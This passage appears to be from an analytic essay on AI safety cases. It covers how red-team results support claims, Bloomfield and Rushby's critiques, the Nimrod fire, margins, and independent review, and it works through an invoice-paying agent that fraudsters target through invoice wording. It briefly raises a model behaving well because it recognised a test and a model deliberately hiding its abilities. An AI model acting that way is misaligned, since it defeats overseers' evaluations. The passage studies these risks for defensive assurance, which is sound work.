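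Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The accord treats all controls alike, whether a company has proved that they work or only tested them. The January standards could still distinguish between the two.

### From a test result to a safety claim

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that AI assurance lacks theories connecting what developers measure with what they want to claim. In conventional software, for example, testers might find no errors with a prescribed set of tests and want to claim that the program contains no unreachable code (instructions that no input can run). An accepted theory of that kind of testing explains why the result supports the claim.

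An AI developer might report that a red team tried for 200 hours to get a model to help with a weapon and failed. The developer needs to know whether criminals will fail too, but no accepted theory supports inferring that from the red team's result. A certificate avoids this problem for the property it covers, because a theorem links the evidence to the claim. The 3/n rule provides that link for a random sample of ordinary requests.

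Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking how much a piece of evidence should change an assessor's mind, and whether it would also fit the opposite claim. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that a safeguard has a serious hole, and a red team then finds nothing. The assessor should be only 56% confident that there is no hole if the team would miss a real one 80% of the time, but 95% confident if the team would miss it 5% of the time. A report that a team found nothing is of little use without an estimate of how often that team misses serious holes. Developers can get a rough estimate by planting holes and counting how many the team misses.

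Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describe a different check, which compares an automated system for attacking the company's safeguards against biological weapons with its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find weaknesses. By October 2026 the company had built the system and judged that it had met the goal of matching or beating the combined findings of everyone in the bounty. This is good evidence that the system is better at finding weaknesses than the bounty, but it doesn't show how many weaknesses both missed.

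Bloomfield and Rushby generally consider analytic arguments stronger than probabilistic ones. Their example is the fear that a civil nuclear reactor might explode like a bomb. The best answer is that the core doesn't contain enough of the right material, which is a stronger argument than a calculation showing that a melting core is very unlikely to form an explosive arrangement. Similarly, an agent with no connection to a bank account can't make a payment, which is a better reason for confidence than thousands of tests in which a connected agent behaved well.

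But Bloomfield and Rushby also criticize the leading proposal for proving AI systems safe, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They list eight steps in building a critical system and find that the paper explicitly covers only three: describing the environment, writing the safety requirements and verifying the system against them. It leaves out the search for hazards, the check that the requirements deal with those hazards, and the overall safety case. They regard these three omitted steps as the most difficult and failure-prone.

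Aviation accidents have come from bad requirements rather than bad verification, so more proof there would strengthen verification, the step that has caused the least trouble. A certificate provides only better verification, but developers of learned models also need a better search for hazards.

One of their complaints is partly out of date. In 2024 they found that company frameworks mentioned only weak tests and adjustments to the model itself, which they likened to a fox guarding a henhouse. Anthropic's 2026 policy also includes access controls, monitoring and separate classifiers that screen for dangerous requests. The classifiers are trained models too, so the evidence for them still comes from testing.

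### Do safety cases only confirm what their authors believe?

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Escaped fuel had probably reached a hot pipe. Engineers had missed this danger in the safety case they completed the year before. The contractor had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years.

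Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made a more general objection in a 2011 paper on using safety cases in regulation. People whose job is to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She would rather have engineers look for ways the system could be dangerous.

AI developers have at least as much reason to deceive themselves as the Nimrod's engineers did. They want to release the model, and most of them use it every day without seeing anything go wrong.

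Feakins and colleagues see a related weakness in published work on AI safety cases. Most of it treats the case as something a developer writes after finishing the model, to justify releasing it. The main argument is then that tests found no dangerous behaviour. Aircraft makers also test, but their argument rests on decisions made throughout the design. In one published AI template, the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests on test evidence with no argument connecting the two, which is the gap that Bloomfield and Rushby describe.

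Bloomfield and Rushby, who defend safety cases, propose countering confirmation bias by writing doubts into the case as separate claims, which they call defeaters. For example, a developer might have to record the doubt that the model behaved well because it recognised the test. The doubt stays in the case until someone refutes it or a named person accepts the remaining risk. They also suggest counter-cases, in which someone argues that the system is unsafe.

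This answers Leveson's objection only if somebody has a reason to raise doubts that are hard to refute. A team that wants to release a model can fill its safety case with doubts that are easy to refute. A counter-case written by people who gain nothing from the release would be harder to manipulate.

Haddon-Cave suggested renaming safety cases "risk cases". Some AI researchers now propose that regulators review both a safety case, arguing that a system is safe, and a risk case, arguing that it is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them, and that the UK Ministry of Defence considered the idea and rejected it. That history doesn't show that using two opposing documents would work badly, and Bloomfield and Rushby, who have spent decades working on safety cases, recommend something very similar.

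Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that safety cases would harm how developers think, and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does gather evidence about risks, from the start of development. This is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't show that companies under commercial pressure would use it properly. The Nimrod's engineers were also supposed to look for hazards, and they didn't do so properly.

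A regulator could instead prescribe particular safeguards. This would leave developers much less freedom in how they argue for safety, but a safeguard can remain prescribed after the evidence no longer supports it, as happened with the welded steel joint before the Northridge earthquake. Clymer and colleagues, in an early paper on AI safety cases, suggested turning good arguments into fixed standards. Feakins and colleagues reject this because they think a safety case should adapt to its context. One possible compromise, modeled on the prequalified joints introduced after Northridge, is to let developers reuse an accepted argument within published limits and require a new one outside them.

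### How far does the comparison with engineering hold?

Structural engineers could set safety factors partly because they had stable materials and many similar buildings to learn from. Developers of frontier models have no equivalent of either. They also face adversaries, such as fraudsters, who look for the weakest safeguard, and a safeguard's failure can be harder to notice than a building's collapse.

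Building codes also bind every builder. AI developers have no equivalent, and Anthropic gives this as its main reason for weakening its own commitments. It argues that if one developer stops to add safeguards while the rest carry on, those with the weakest protections will set the pace of development. A company may therefore have a good estimate of the margin it needs and still not keep to it.

Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to learn from safety engineering, but they accept that many of its quantitative methods may not apply to AI. They expect formal methods to struggle with large networks, because people have long doubted that these methods are practical even for more modest software. The proofs of 2026 have weakened those doubts for software but not for large networks.

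However, engineers rarely had conditions as good as these. Fireproofing hid cracks in steel frames, and beams grew larger while the rule for their joints stayed the same. Some engineers also deal with deliberate attacks. Nuclear designers state a "design basis threat", the strongest attack that a plant must withstand, so that a reviewer can check the defences against a specific attack.

Anthropic's policy similarly distinguishes between people with an undergraduate science degree, well-funded teams, and groups backed by leading states. A developer might have a strong case that a safeguard would stop people with a science degree, but no case that it would stop a state-backed group.

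Margins lack a unit, which is a more serious difference, but developers can sometimes create one. The EU Code allows this, because it requires measurable levels of risk and a margin that accounts for how accurate similar assessments have been. Suppose a company requires stronger safeguards for any model that scores 50% on a test of dangerous knowledge. For each of its last five models, the company compares the score before release with the best score anyone obtained afterwards, and finds that the later scores were higher by 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16 percentage points.

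The average increase is 10 points and the standard deviation is 4.7. With the factor of 2.33 that Annex D uses for five results, the company should allow for an increase of

*10 + 2.33 × 4.7 ≈ 21 points.*

It should therefore add the safeguards once a model scores 29% before release. These figures are illustrative, and the method assumes the next model will resemble the last five. That assumption could fail if a model deliberately hid its abilities. Even so, an auditor can check a 21-point margin that comes with a stated reason, which isn't possible when a safety case only calls its margin "appropriate".

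Safety researchers also disagree about whether good organisations can make up for dangerous technology. Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and whose failures spread too fast to stop. Other researchers studied "high-reliability organisations", such as aircraft carrier crews, and found that training, backup systems and attention to small errors could keep accidents rare. Bloomfield and Rushby treat the two views as complementary.

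One paper on safety cases implies that arguments about a developer's culture matter only for models with low capability, since a good culture can't prove much about a very capable model. Feakins and colleagues think the opposite, because people who work with a dangerous system they don't understand depend more on good organisation.

The high-reliability approach works best when people can see small errors, report them and correct them. It suits many of an AI company's internal procedures, such as those for deciding who may change a model and what happens after a failed test. It helps less with a model whose failures stay hidden. Perrow's argument leads to more direct advice, which is to slow the spread of failures. For example, a developer can release an update to 1% of users first, which limits the damage and leaves time to react before the update reaches everyone.

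Bloomfield and Rushby warn that the most critical systems need failure rates so low that nobody has personal experience of them. Developers can't reach such rates by applying everyday methods more carefully, so they need different methods. This is one of the better arguments for certificates in AI, even if only small parts of a system can have them.

### What to require of a certificate

AI developers can adopt engineering practices that don't depend on stable physics, though they can't copy the size of an engineering safety factor. If a safety case relies on a certificate, it should begin by stating what the certificate covers, in words that the people relying on it can understand. "Formally verified" doesn't do this, but "No email can cause a refund to a card that didn't pay for the order" comes much closer, provided that the case then states the assumptions.

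The case should then list the hazards that the certificate doesn't address. Bloomfield and Rushby found this step missing from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. For the refund certificate, the list would include customers who lie about broken parcels and staff who approve a payment without reading it.

Someone also has to test the assumptions. Most of the bugs researchers have found in verified software were in the code, tools and specifications around the proof, so testers should start there. For each assumption, the case should record who checked it, how and when, and what kind of change would make it false. For example, the assumption that only staff can edit a list of bank accounts might fail the next time the company installs new accounting software.

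A safety case should require developers to write down their assumptions whether they use a heuristic or a certifiable method. Requiring this only for certificates would discourage proofs, because reviewers can spend weeks criticising assumptions that are easy to find.

### What to require of a heuristic

The safety case for a heuristic should describe the sample behind each result. A reviewer needs to know how the testers chose the test cases, how many were independent, how they differed from real use, and how often the graders made mistakes. The developer should also state how many versions of the model it tested and discarded.

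The EU Code requires companies to give regulators at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five examples help regulators see what kind of test was run, but they can't confirm a failure rate, since five clean examples are consistent with a rate of up to 45%. Regulators can ask for more under the Code, and they should do so for any important claim.

If there is little evidence, the developer should claim less, as engineers must under Annex D, or restrict the model's use until there is more. Claiming less doesn't correct for an unrepresentative sample. If the developer has tested a model only in English, more English tests can't justify releasing it in Hindi. The approval should cover only the conditions that the tests represented.

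Finally, the case should state in advance which conditions would end the approval. Companies that sign the EU Code must already report the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. Each condition should be observable, such as "a tester defeats the safeguard in under ten hours". Without such conditions, the company would have to decide how serious a problem is just when withdrawing the model is most expensive. The case should also name a person with the power to withdraw the model.

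### Independent review and errors in both directions

A developer shouldn't be the only judge of either kind of evidence. A program can check the steps of a proof, so the reviewer's main task is to compare the specification with what people need. For a heuristic, the reviewer should be able to run tests that the developer hasn't seen.

The EU Code has fairly strong rules on independent evaluation. Companies must normally give some independent evaluators free access to a model after its release, including a version with the fewest safeguards. They may not train the model on the evaluators' tests without permission, and they usually may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

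Anthropic says its Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power in April 2026 to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. That is better than leaving the choice to the managers whose work is under review. Under the American accord, each company hires its own auditor. An auditor that depends on a company for its next contract has a reason to be lenient, so the accord would be stronger if auditors could choose their tests and publish the results.

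Developers should also report errors that made a system look more dangerous than it was, as nuclear operators must. For example, if a verifier rejected a safe design because someone entered the wrong limit, the same mistake may have caused it to accept an unsafe one.

### A safety case for an agent that pays invoices

Suppose a wholesaler wants an AI agent to pay 20,000 supplier invoices a year. The wholesaler can choose a restricted design with a certificate or a trained design that handles more invoices. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

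| | Restricted, certified design | Trained design |
|---|---|---|
| How it works | Pays only accounts on a list that staff control, and no more than the matching order | Judges each invoice itself, after training on past frauds |
| Invoices paid without staff | 14,000 | 19,000 |
| Claim about fraud | No wording in an invoice can send money to an unapproved account | Fraudsters will rarely succeed |
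| Main evidence | A proof about the program that releases payments | Five expert teams tried to obtain a payment and failed |
| Scope | Every invoice, if only staff can change the list and every payment goes through the program | Attackers like the testers, and this version of the model |
| What ends the approval | Anyone finds another way to change the list or make a payment | A fraudulent payment, or an update without new tests |

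Each invoice that goes to staff costs £4 to process. The restricted design sends them 5,000 more a year than the trained one, so it costs an extra £20,000 a year.

The two designs differ little in ordinary mistakes. Each paid a random sample of 3,000 past invoices without an error, which supports an error rate below 1 in 1,000. At that rate, the restricted design would make at most 14 mistakes a year and the trained one at most 19, and honest suppliers usually return money they weren't owed.

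Fraud matters more. The wholesaler's bank lets the agent pay out up to £40,000 a day, and staff compare payments with deliveries every ten working days, so someone who discovers a successful trick could take £400,000 before anyone notices.

Each of the five test teams put in as much effort as the wholesaler expects from fraudsters in a year. If the chance of a successful attack in a year is *q*, all five teams fail with probability (1 − *q*)⁵. This falls to 5% when *q* is 45%, so the tests can't rule out a 45% chance of losing £400,000 in a year, which is an expected loss of £180,000.

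The certificate rules out this kind of fraud as long as its assumptions are true. The wholesaler thinks there is a 2% chance each year that one of them is false and that a fraudster takes advantage. That gives an expected loss of £8,000. The restricted design's extra £20,000 is then worth paying if the trained design's *q* is above

*2% + £20,000/£400,000 = 7%.*

Showing with 95% confidence that *q* is below 7% would take 42 teams without a success.

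This comparison is unfair to the trained design in one respect, because the 45% is the most that the tests allow, while the 2% is only the wholesaler's opinion. If the wholesaler also used its opinion for the trained design, and put *q* at 5%, the trained design would be the better choice. A reviewer should therefore ask what supports the 2%. If the only support is five failed attempts to break the assumptions, the true figure could again be as high as 45%.

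The certificate's real advantage is that people can inspect its assumptions as well as attack them. An engineer can list every account with permission to edit the suppliers' bank details (perhaps six) and every program that can send instructions to the bank (perhaps two). Nobody can list all the wordings that might persuade a trained model to pay a fraudster. A judgement of 2% may be reasonable if the engineer's list is short and complete, but it isn't if staff add permissions every week without telling anyone.

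The wholesaler can also combine the designs by having the payment program let the trained model pay accounts that aren't on the list, but only up to £500 a day in total. Engineers can prove that the program enforces this limit, using information-flow control to keep the text of an invoice from changing the limit. The model could then pay about half of the extra 5,000 invoices, mostly small ones, which would save £10,000 a year in staff time.

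A successful trick would now cost the wholesaler at most £5,000 before the next comparison with deliveries. The arrangement is worth having even if one attack is certain to succeed every year, so the wholesaler can adopt it without settling whether *q* is 5% or 45%. After the first fraud, though, it needs to withdraw the model's permission and find out what happened. If staff got used to small losses and let the payments continue, fraudsters could take £125,000 over 250 working days.

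The case also has to cover the staff, who still decide on about 3,500 invoices a year. If nearly all of these are genuine, staff may start to approve them without looking, and a fraudster would then have a better chance with an invoice that the program refuses. The certificate doesn't cover anything that staff approve. The wholesaler could test the staff by adding a few fake invoices each month and counting how many they pay. It should also record how many genuine invoices the program refuses, because needless refusals make staff more likely to ignore later ones.
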